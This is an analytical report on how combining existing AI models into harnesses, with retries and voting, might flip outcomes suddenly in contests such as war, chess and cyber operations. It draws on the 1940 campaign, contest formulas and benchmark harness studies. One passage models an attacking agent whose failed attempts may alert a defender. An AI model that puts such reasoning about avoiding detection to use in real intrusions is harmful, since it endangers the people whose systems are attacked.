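# Where combining existing AI models could change outcomes suddenly: cyber operations, trading, AI research and other contests

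## Why gradual improvement can bring a sudden result

A technology can improve gradually for years and then suddenly change an outcome, if that outcome depends on a contest that one side wins and the other loses. In May 1940 Germany attacked France and the Low Countries with ground forces about the size of its opponents', and six weeks later France had to accept an armistice. Much of Germany's advantage came from how it used weapons that both sides had. Something similar could happen with artificial intelligence (AI) wherever people compete. Someone could combine existing AI models into a working system and change the results of a contest within weeks or months, without a new model. In most uses of AI, however, a firm hands over one task at a time and the savings add up over years. Telling the two situations apart requires care about what happened in 1940 and what people mean by a sudden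 change.

### France, May 1940

Robert Doughty's *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974) counts 2,431 French and 2,439 German tanks ready for combat on the western front, excluding command vehicles. Counts vary, mostly with what the historian includes. Doughty's French figure combines 2,285 battle tanks and 146 lighter combat vehicles, and other counts put the French total above 3,000. If the higher counts are right, tank numbers explain France's defeat even less. Richard Shuster's *Trying Not to Lose It* (2023) compares the armies as a whole, with 135 German divisions against 151 Allied ones, and judges their combat power roughly equal, except that Germany had the larger air force.

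Germany put its ten armoured divisions into one large armoured group, two separate corps and a single separate division. France spread three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 independent tank battalions among eight armies, and sent them into battle piecemeal. French doctrine used tanks to support infantry in slow, methodical attacks, whereas the Germans assigned the main effort to their armoured divisions and gave the commanders wide freedom to use their own judgement. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* describes the air support these divisions received as a new kind of airpower.

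This contrast is a little too neat, because France also massed some of its tanks. Louis-Guilhem Larchet, a French officer, points out in The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* that France had grouped two of its mechanised divisions into a cavalry corps, whose tanks he rates as more mobile than the German ones and better at piercing armour. In mid-May, at Gembloux in Belgium, the French won what he calls the biggest tank battle fought up to that time. But they had massed these tanks in the wrong place. The Germans had already broken the front at Sedan, far to the south, so the French could not exploit their victory.

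Shuster traces that mistake to the Allied plan. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, expected the main German blow in central Belgium and sent his best and most mobile troops there, including an army he had earlier held in reserve. The main German force instead came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes and struck the weak centre of the French line, between Sedan and Dinant, where it was far stronger than the defenders. The Allied troops who might have stopped it were fighting other German forces some 240 kilometres away and could not break off and move in time.

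The French also had the idea of an armoured division. According to Doughty, General J. E. Estienne called for a primitive one in 1922, and Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a plan for a separate armoured corps in 1934. But de Gaulle tied his plan to a professional army of 100,000 volunteers. French politicians distrusted professional armies as a danger to the republic, and the generals preferred mass mobilisation, so the argument over who should serve crowded out the argument over tanks. Although the parts and the design had existed in France for years, the country did not form its first armoured division until October 1939, seven months before the attack.

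Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) develops this kind of observation into a general theory. He argues that numbers and technology decide battles only in interaction with force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its equipment. On his account, firepower since about 1900 has been so lethal that massed troops moving in the open do not survive. Armies that succeed rely on cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that act independently, and on a larger scale they keep reserves and concentrate forces at chosen points. An army that masters these methods is fairly well protected from its enemy's better weapons, while one that has not suffers their full effect, so the same new weapon can look decisive against one opponent and disappointing against another. Forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War show how inaccurate predictions can be when they count only equipment.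 Even the closest estimate of American casualties was more than double the real number, and some official ones were over 200 times too high.

However, Biddle finds that when both armies had mastered these methods, results changed surprisingly little over the twentieth century, despite enormous changes in weapons. He attributes lopsided outcomes to a gap in skill. This implies that an advantage from using technology better shrinks as rivals copy the methods behind it.

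Historians of the campaign raise the more basic objection that the German method may not deserve so much of the credit. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), first published in 1995 as the official German history, holds that both countries had solid military systems and sound plans, and that neither the German victory nor the French defeat was inevitable. In CBS News' *Historians* (2010), an anniversary report, he adds that the German command was preparing for another long struggle like the First World War and that the speed of events completely surprised it. The same report describes how German scouts crossed the river Meuse at Houx on the night of 12 May, using a weir that was still standing because two French units could not agree which of them should blow it up. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book on the campaign, Lloyd Clark sees an extremely risky traditional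 operation that profited from chance, weather and an inflexible enemy. The outcome might have been different if the Allies had rushed reinforcements to the Meuse when the Germans reached it.

Other historians in the CBS News report think that commanders as aggressive as Erwin Rommel and Heinz Guderian would probably have won even without the breakthroughs at Houx and Sedan. But the same approach failed against the Soviet Union a year later, and nobody can rerun May 1940 with the weir demolished. One victory with this many causes is weak evidence for a threshold, a level of skill above which an army wins. It does support the more modest claim that the forces were evenly matched enough for small things, such as a better way of using tanks, to decide the fate of a country. Luck could also decide it, so a modest improvement improves the odds, but an army could still easily lose.

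### Jumps in a measure and jumps in consequences

The fighting in 1940 had a sudden result, even though no tank that year was a sudden technical leap over the tanks of 1939. People who argue about whether AI progress will be sudden often treat two questions as one. The first is whether some measure of performance, such as speed, range or a test score, will jump. The second is whether the consequences, such as who wins, who gets rich or how many people die, will change suddenly. Either can happen without the other.

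*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, substantially updated in 2020) deals with the first question. The researchers looked for technologies with a reputation for abrupt progress, chose a measure for each and gathered historical data. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each jump was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the new value is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the new value lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

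They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve contained one that was both large and robust. Behind those twelve stand ten events, which Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes one by one:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858, for the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (two events), for the speed of a short message
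- the Paris Gun of 1918, for altitude
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, for the speed of crossing
- the George Washington Bridge, for the length of a span
- nuclear weapons, for explosive effect by weight
- the first intercontinental missile, for the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor of 1987, for the temperature at which it works

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies, including the ten cases in 38 trends, as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend in warship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-accelerating curve that fits the earlier data rather well.

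Several of the ten changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells carried a small payload and could reliably hit nothing smaller than a city. Penicillin, by contrast, did a great deal of good, yet AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, partly because earlier treatments had already improved so much. Grace reports that the 16 trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for the other 22. The three trends meant to capture overall value had none, though they were also the hardest to measure. A sudden rise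 in one measured feature of an AI system is therefore not, on its own, a good reason to expect a sudden change in the world.

Both of the AI trends in the collection were smooth by this standard. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the existing trend. The rating of the best chess program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Over the same period, computers went from losing to the world chess champion to beating him. Steady gains in strength can reverse the result of a match because one side wins and the other loses, however small the difference between them.

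The 1919 flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine managed about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of record ocean liners six years later. But aircraft could not yet cross an ocean, so their speed did not affect the record for crossings. When their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic, the record reflected all those years of improvement in speed at once, and the crossing became about four times faster than the fastest liner's. Grace notes that anyone who had watched rockets could have forecast the missile jump in the same way, since a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Such jumps can be predictable if one tracks the right quantity and knows the threshold it must reach.

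### Models, harnesses and agents

For AI, the counterpart of force employment is how people use models. A model is a program that a developer trains by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program gives useful output. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing between sessions unless something feeds the earlier material back in.

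Integration means connecting existing models to tools, memory, other models and working procedures without training a new model. A harness is the software around a model that makes these connections in practice. It gives the model information, runs the actions its output calls for (such as a search or a few lines of code) and manages its memory. An agent is a model that works in a harness and takes many actions in sequence towards a goal. For example, an agent repairing a website might read the error log, change the code, run the tests and start again if they fail.

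Opponents may well have the same model, as France and Germany both had tanks. Many companies sell access to their models, and some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Any advantage then has to come from how each side integrates the model. Such an advantage could appear and vanish much faster than Germany's could in 1940, because an armoured division takes months or years to recruit and train, while software can be copied at almost no cost.

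### Four tests for a battle-like domain

Whether better integration produces a sudden result depends mainly on the activity it is used for. An activity is a battle-like domain if it meets four conditions. An opponent actively resists. The result is discrete, so nearly winning counts for little. Most of the prize goes to the winner. The loser has little time to respond before the result becomes hard to undo.

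Two families who send sealed bids for the same house are in such a contest on a small scale. If one bids £400,000 and the other £401,000, a difference of a quarter of one per cent decides who gets the entire house, and the losing family finds out too late to raise its offer. By contrast, nobody is trying to stop a medical practice from using a model to draft its letters. A slightly better model saves a few more minutes on each letter, no single letter decides anything, and a neighbouring practice keeps its own patients and can buy the same software next year. This is cumulative adoption, in which a technology spreads task by task and firm by firm, and the gains add up without a single decisive result.

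The campaign of 1940 passes all four tests, and what followed shows how much the last one matters. Larchet notes in The Strategy Bridge that Britain and the Soviet Union survived where France fell, and he credits geography at least as much as military capability. Britain had time to rebuild its army behind the Channel, but the Meuse protected France for only a few days.

Many activities pass some of the tests and fail others. Shops, for example, have active opponents, but customers switch between them a few at a time, so a better-run shop usually gains market share over months. An activity that passes all four tests can flip, meaning that one side goes from probably losing to probably winning (in numbers, from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance). The advantage needed for a flip varies considerably between kinds of contest, as simple formulas for the chance of winning show.

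## How a small advantage becomes a lopsided result

Economists call such a formula a contest success function. It gives each side's chance of winning from the effort or strength of both. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbies spend money to win favours from a government. If one side has strength x and its opponent has strength y, the first side's chance of winning is

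p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. Equal sides each win half the time at any m, but a side that is 20% stronger wins about 55% of the time at m = 1, 71% at m = 5 and 97% at m = 20.

### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of x to y, so economists call it the ratio form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, finds two of its properties implausible for war. First, under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, even if its opponent commits only one soldier. In practice, a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because the victor has to find and carry off the spoils. Second, reinforcements should matter most when they turn a slightly smaller force into a slightly larger one, but in the ratio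 form they matter most while the side is still weaker than its opponent.

Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k plays the role of m. The formula gives a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest where the two sides commit equal amounts. If k = 0.04 and the opponent commits 100 units, a side that commits nothing still has about a 2% chance of winning.

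Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, where the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits fights in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the winners get tired or distracted. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, also builds his model of war on differences, but notes that other economists have modified this form because the odds change when both forces grow by the same factor. With k = 0.04, a force of 120 has a 69% chance of beating a force of 100, while a force of 1,200 has a 99.97% chance of beating 1,000. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases.

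The choice between the ratio form and the difference form matters less than it seems. In a highly decisive contest, with m = 20, the ratio form is steepest when a side has 99.5% of its opponent's strength, which for most purposes is equality. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya also point out in *Contest Functions* that the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms of the two sides' strengths. For AI the ratio form is usually more convenient, because people tend to describe progress in proportions, such as twice the speed or half the errors.

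Neither formula distinguishes between having more resources and using them better. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a chapter of mathematics lecture notes, adds a number λ for one side's fighting skill. When both sides make equal effort, the odds are λ to 1 in that side's favor. If better integration makes each unit of one side's effort count as 1.2 units, λ is 1.2^m. With the same models and budget as its opponent, that side would have odds of 1.2 to 1 at m = 1, but about 38 to 1 at m = 20.

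### How long a flip takes

The ratio form also gives the time that a flip takes under steady progress. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and in this form they equal (x/y)^m. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m · ln(x/y)

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so the log-odds are −ln 9. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the log-odds are +ln 9. A flip therefore needs a rise of 2 · ln 9, or about 4.4. If ln(x/y) grows at a steady rate g per year, the log-odds grow at m · g per year, and

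time for a flip = 2 · ln 9 / (m · g)

The table below assumes, for illustration, that one side's strength relative to its opponent doubles every year, so g is ln 2, or about 0.69. Nobody has measured such a rate for any of the contests in this report.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 20% advantage | Growth in relative strength needed for a flip | Time for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 81-fold | 6.3 years |
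| 5 | 71% | 2.4-fold | 15 months |
| 20 | 97% | 1.25-fold | just under 4 months |

The growth column matters most for integration, because a better harness may bring one large improvement instead of steady growth. A single 25% improvement is enough for a flip at m = 20, but at m = 1 it raises a 10% chance of winning only to about 12%.

The gain g is measured relative to the opponent. If both sides double their strength every year, g is zero and the flip never happens. If one side doubles every year while the other grows by 80%, the flip at m = 20 takes about two years instead of four months. So nobody can forecast a flip from one side's progress alone.

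Steady progress can also look like a long run of failure followed by a sudden reversal if observers track only wins and losses. In a contest with m = 20, a side with half its opponent's strength has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If its relative strength then doubles every year, its chance stays below 10% for the first ten months, reaches 50% after twelve and passes 90% after about fourteen.

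### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat in 1916 in which an advantage grows during the fight. Every fighter can fire at every enemy and destroys them at a constant rate. If all fighters are equally good, the larger side loses fighters more slowly, which increases its advantage and slows its losses further. The difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays the same throughout the battle, so the model is called the "square law". If 1,000 fight 800 until one side has nobody left, the larger side has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. It starts with 25% more fighters and destroys the whole opposing force while losing 400 of its own.

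Organisation can have the same effect without any advantage in numbers. Suppose both sides have 1,000 equal fighters, but one sends them in as two groups of 500, one after the other. The concentrated side has about 866 fighters left after defeating the first group and 707 after the second. The case for massing tanks in May 1940 rests on similar reasoning. Individual quality counts for less than numbers in this model, because a side's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. Each of 800 fighters would have to be about 56% more effective to match a force of 1,000.

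Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's model as the extreme case of the ratio form, with infinite m, because the stronger side always wins. The equations describe the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 fairly well but fit many other battles poorly. In real battles, reinforcements arrive, and commanders usually retreat long before they lose their last fighter. Cover and dispersion, which Biddle puts at the centre of modern tactics, also break the assumption that everyone can fire at everyone. If both sides are hidden and have to fire blindly into an area, losses follow a linear law instead, and a force of 1,000 that wipes out a force of 800 has only 200 survivors.

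A side may also give up, which can make the result more lopsided than if it had fought. In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, with k = 0.04, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more to gain commits about 66 units. Its opponent's best reply is to commit nothing, which leaves the opponent with just under a 7% chance of winning. Ewerhart finds that when the stakes are closer, the weaker side may switch unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking in force, a pattern he calls insurgency. A long run of one-sided results is therefore weak evidence of high decisiveness, because the losers may have stopped trying.

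### Chess

Chess is one of the few contests in which people have recorded both strength and results for decades. Under the Elo system each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts what share of the points each player will score, with a draw worth half a point. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a formula for the expected score that amounts to

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

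where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player with 200 more points should score just under 76%. This is Hirshleifer's difference form applied to ratings. It is also the ratio form with m = 1, if one defines strength so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold advantage.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the first complete chess program, in 1957, had a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, though the sources for this are weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. In July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. These figures imply a gain of about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one notable jump, worth about four years of progress, in 2008. The jump seems to have come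 from both faster computers and a strong new version of Rybka, which the Swedish association that rates the programs introduced at the same time.

Chess programs' results against people changed much more abruptly than their ratings. According to Andy Jones, an AI researcher, the programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, while grandmasters went from winning about 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing about 90% of them ten years later.

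The rate is about right, but the timing does not match the Elo formula. A player rated about 382 points below an opponent has an expected score of 10%, and a player rated about 382 points above has an expected score of 90%. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes a gain of about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate is a gain of 500 points, which is only enough to go from 19% to 81%.

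The starting date is doubtful too. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Deep Blue was a specialised machine and six games are a small sample, but programs on ordinary computers were probably not far behind. If programs gained 50 points a year in the years up to Rybka, the best program of 2000 was rated about 2600. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and a grandmaster with that rating could have expected to score about 36% against the program, far below 90%. By the same estimate, the reversal for such a player ran from about 1990 to 2006. These figures are rough because the Swedish association rates programs by their games against each other, and its scale may not match the human one exactly.

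Jones's main point still holds. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion, but most of the change in their results against any one grandmaster happened within about 15 of those years.

A match of many games is also more decisive than a single game. Suppose one player has about a 55% chance of winning each game, as with a 20% advantage at m = 1, and there are no draws. That player has about an 82% chance of winning most of 101 games, the same as in a single game with m of about 8. Many small encounters can therefore add up to a decisive contest, provided that luck in one does not carry over to the next. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war made up of separate battles. Each battle works like an auction in which every bidder pays and the highest bid wins, but the model gives a reason to use the ratio form for the war as a whole.

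### Planning further ahead than an opponent

Chess programs owe much of their strength to looking ahead, and the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planning depth could also bring sudden advantages in conflicts between states. It defines a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably evaluate the consequences. It argues that many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly some steps later. Its standard example is a change to supply arrangements. An army might adopt a shorter supply route and discover, four decisions later, that all its fuel depends on one bridge. If its planners look only three decisions ahead, they will miss this danger, and an opponent who looks five ahead can arrange for them to choose that route.

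According to this argument, a planner that looks slightly further ahead than its opponent gains little until its lead covers the depth of a trap. It can then set traps that the opponent cannot see, so a steady increase in computing power could produce a jump in its abilities. Pruet and colleagues add that setting such traps becomes rational if a successful one brings a large gain and a failed one causes only a moderate loss.

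However, they give no figures for how deep typical military traps are, or for how far ahead any general staff or AI system can plan. Chess provides some support for the idea. Regan describes how the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. Players had assumed that the rook must stay close to its king. Thompson's program Belle had a complete table of the ending, which showed that the rook could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. Browne had 50 moves to win and failed. After a lot of study, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

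The history of chess ratings suggests that sudden gains from looking further ahead mostly blend into steady improvement. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and a program must examine about six times as many positions for each extra move it looks ahead, even with the standard method for skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. Programs gained depth one move at a time. Each extra move should have exposed traps they had missed before, yet their ratings rose smoothly. This is probably because traps in chess vary in depth, so seeing one move further reveals only some of them. Planning depth would change results suddenly only in a contest where one trap matters more than all the others, or where many traps have about the same depth.

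Chess players can also see the whole board, while military planners have to guess at much of what their opponent has and intends. The planners' errors accumulate with every step, so the tenth step of a plan may be of very little use.

### Why decisiveness is hard to know

Jia and colleagues interpret m as a measure of noise. In one derivation of the ratio form, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor representing luck, and the side that performs better wins. The more luck varies, the lower m is. As m approaches zero, the outcome becomes pure chance, and as m approaches infinity, the side with more effort always wins.

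m can be low even when the winner takes the whole prize. Jia and colleagues describe innovation tournaments as contests with m = 1. In these tournaments, firms run separate experiments and the firm with the best result takes everything. If one firm runs 120 experiments and its rival runs 100 of the same kind, each of the 220 is equally likely to produce the best result, so the first firm wins with probability 120/220, or about 55%. An activity could therefore pass all four tests for a battle-like domain and still need an 81-fold improvement for a flip.

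Outside games, people have rarely measured m. Battles are among the easier cases, because the number of soldiers gives a rough measure of strength. Sung-Ha Hwang compared the formulas using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and he reports no consensus on whether the ratio or the difference form is more plausible. The battles that take place are also not a fair sample, because commanders who expect to lose may avoid battle and those who expect a close fight may call for reinforcements. Even in chess, Regan notes, players with a 200-point advantage actually score less than 75%, because the ratings are uncertain.

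The value of m also depends on what counts as strength. Suppose a contest has m = 20 when strength means skill, but a team that doubles its spending becomes only 10% more skilful. If strength means spending, the same contest has m below 3, so a side will find it much harder to flip the result by spending more than by discovering a better method.

Some kinds of luck also limit how often the stronger side can win, however large its advantage. If an accident decides 30% of contests like a coin toss, and the stronger side wins all the others, it wins only 85% overall.

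## How joining existing models into a system can produce a jump

A flip at m = 20 requires only a 25% gain in relative strength, and changing the harness around an existing model can sometimes produce a much larger gain. The gain is likely to be largest in tasks where many steps must all succeed, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps, like a simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^32. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step finishes about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. Raising reliability at each step from 80% to 90% adds only about 3 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 69.

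Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to show that a model can complete a task of ln(s) / ln(p) steps with a given chance s. For a 50% chance of finishing, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

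Real models can do worse than the formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main comparison had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later, except for models that reason before they answer.

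The economist Michael Kremer applied the same multiplication to production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a firm's output depends on the product of the quality of all its tasks, so one bad task can ruin the value of the rest, and improving one task is worth more when the others go well. In the 32-step example, raising a single step from 90% to 99% adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of finishing if the other steps are at 90%, and 6.6 points if they are at 99%. People who improve the parts one by one may therefore see little benefit until they reach the last few. One weak step, such as a decision in AI research that still has to wait for a person, can also hold back all the others.

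However, a long chain does not by itself make the change sudden. Raising the chance of finishing 32 steps from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate at each step from 6.9% to 0.33%, about 21-fold. A chain of 3,000 steps needs almost the same reduction, about 22-fold, but starting from a lower error rate. If errors halve every year, the change takes about four and a half years in either case, though it starts later for the longer chain. A jump requires something that cuts the error rate by a large factor all at once.

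### Checking and retrying

Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. Software can often replace one good attempt with several mediocre ones, provided that a check, such as a test of the changed code, shows whether each step has worked. If the check is perfect and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts and may retry each step once will fail only 1% of steps. Its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%, with only 10% more attempts on average.

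The table shows the chance of finishing all 32 steps under these assumptions.

| Reliability per attempt | No retry | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Retries also make a model's steady progress look more sudden. With one retry per step, the model's error rate has to halve only a little over twice for the chance of finishing to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with four and a half times without retries.

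A perfect check is hard to achieve, though. If the check catches only half the errors, one retry raises the 90% agent's chance of finishing from 3% to just 16%.

When there is no way to check an answer, a harness can collect several answers and choose one by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

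Meyerson and colleagues' harness queried the model separately for each move, showing it only the previous move, the current position and the strategy to follow. The harness discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

If the right answer has only one competitor, the chance that it wins such a vote is

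1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. For p = 90% and k = 3 this gives 99.86%, enough to finish 32 steps about 96% of the time. Below p = 50% voting makes things worse, because the wrong answer usually wins.

The researchers supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows only that a harness can make a model carry out instructions very reliably. Voting was less useful in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where combining parallel answers did not match the gains from using a larger model.

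### When retrying fails

Some errors recur on every attempt. If a model misunderstands what a step requires, it may make the same mistake ten times, and ten copies of it may all vote for that mistake. Suppose half of the 90% agent's failures recur this way. Unlimited retries would then raise its reliability to at most 95% per step, and its chance of finishing to at most 19%. Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their simple puzzle, where one move took 18 rounds of voting.

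Other mistakes cannot be undone. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, the agent used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. If 2% of steps end in a mistake like this, the agent's chance of finishing 32 steps is at most about 52%, however good it is at everything else.

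Against an opponent, failed attempts can also give an attacker away. An agent that has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and retries until it succeeds, will fail three or four times on average over 32 steps. If each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the agent out, the agent finishes about 49% of the time. If that chance is 50%, it finishes about 18% of the time. Checking and retrying should therefore help most where the agent can practise in private or work on a copy, and least where the opponent can see every attempt.

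### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of small games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

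The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens earlier material when a conversation gets too long. Each best score came from a different setting for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
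|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for its 62.7% run with the Standard harness.

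OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

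ARC Prize considers the Standard figure the one to use for comparing models, because every company's model works through the same minimal interface. In its view, the Provider Adapter figure instead measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

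The higher figure is probably more relevant to a contest, since competitors use the best set-up they can get. But rivals with access to the same model could also switch on the two settings, because they are a general feature that OpenAI offers its customers. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such settings as fair because they are general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

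The scoring method also widens the gap between Astra's two scores. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model's score for a level at the benchmark's launch was the ratio of the human player's action count to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%. Part of the gap may therefore reflect extra actions rather than unsolved games.

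### Controlled comparisons of harnesses

Other studies suggest that such large effects are unusual among harnesses that already work well. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used programming harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted 447 others. Unlike most earlier comparisons, the study repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

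Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged set-up. Changing the model altered 26%. Across the four models that attempted the larger set of tasks, average scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every request. Cost varied more, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

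Liu and Han did find some real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. The deficit seems to have come largely from answers that ran into a length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed.

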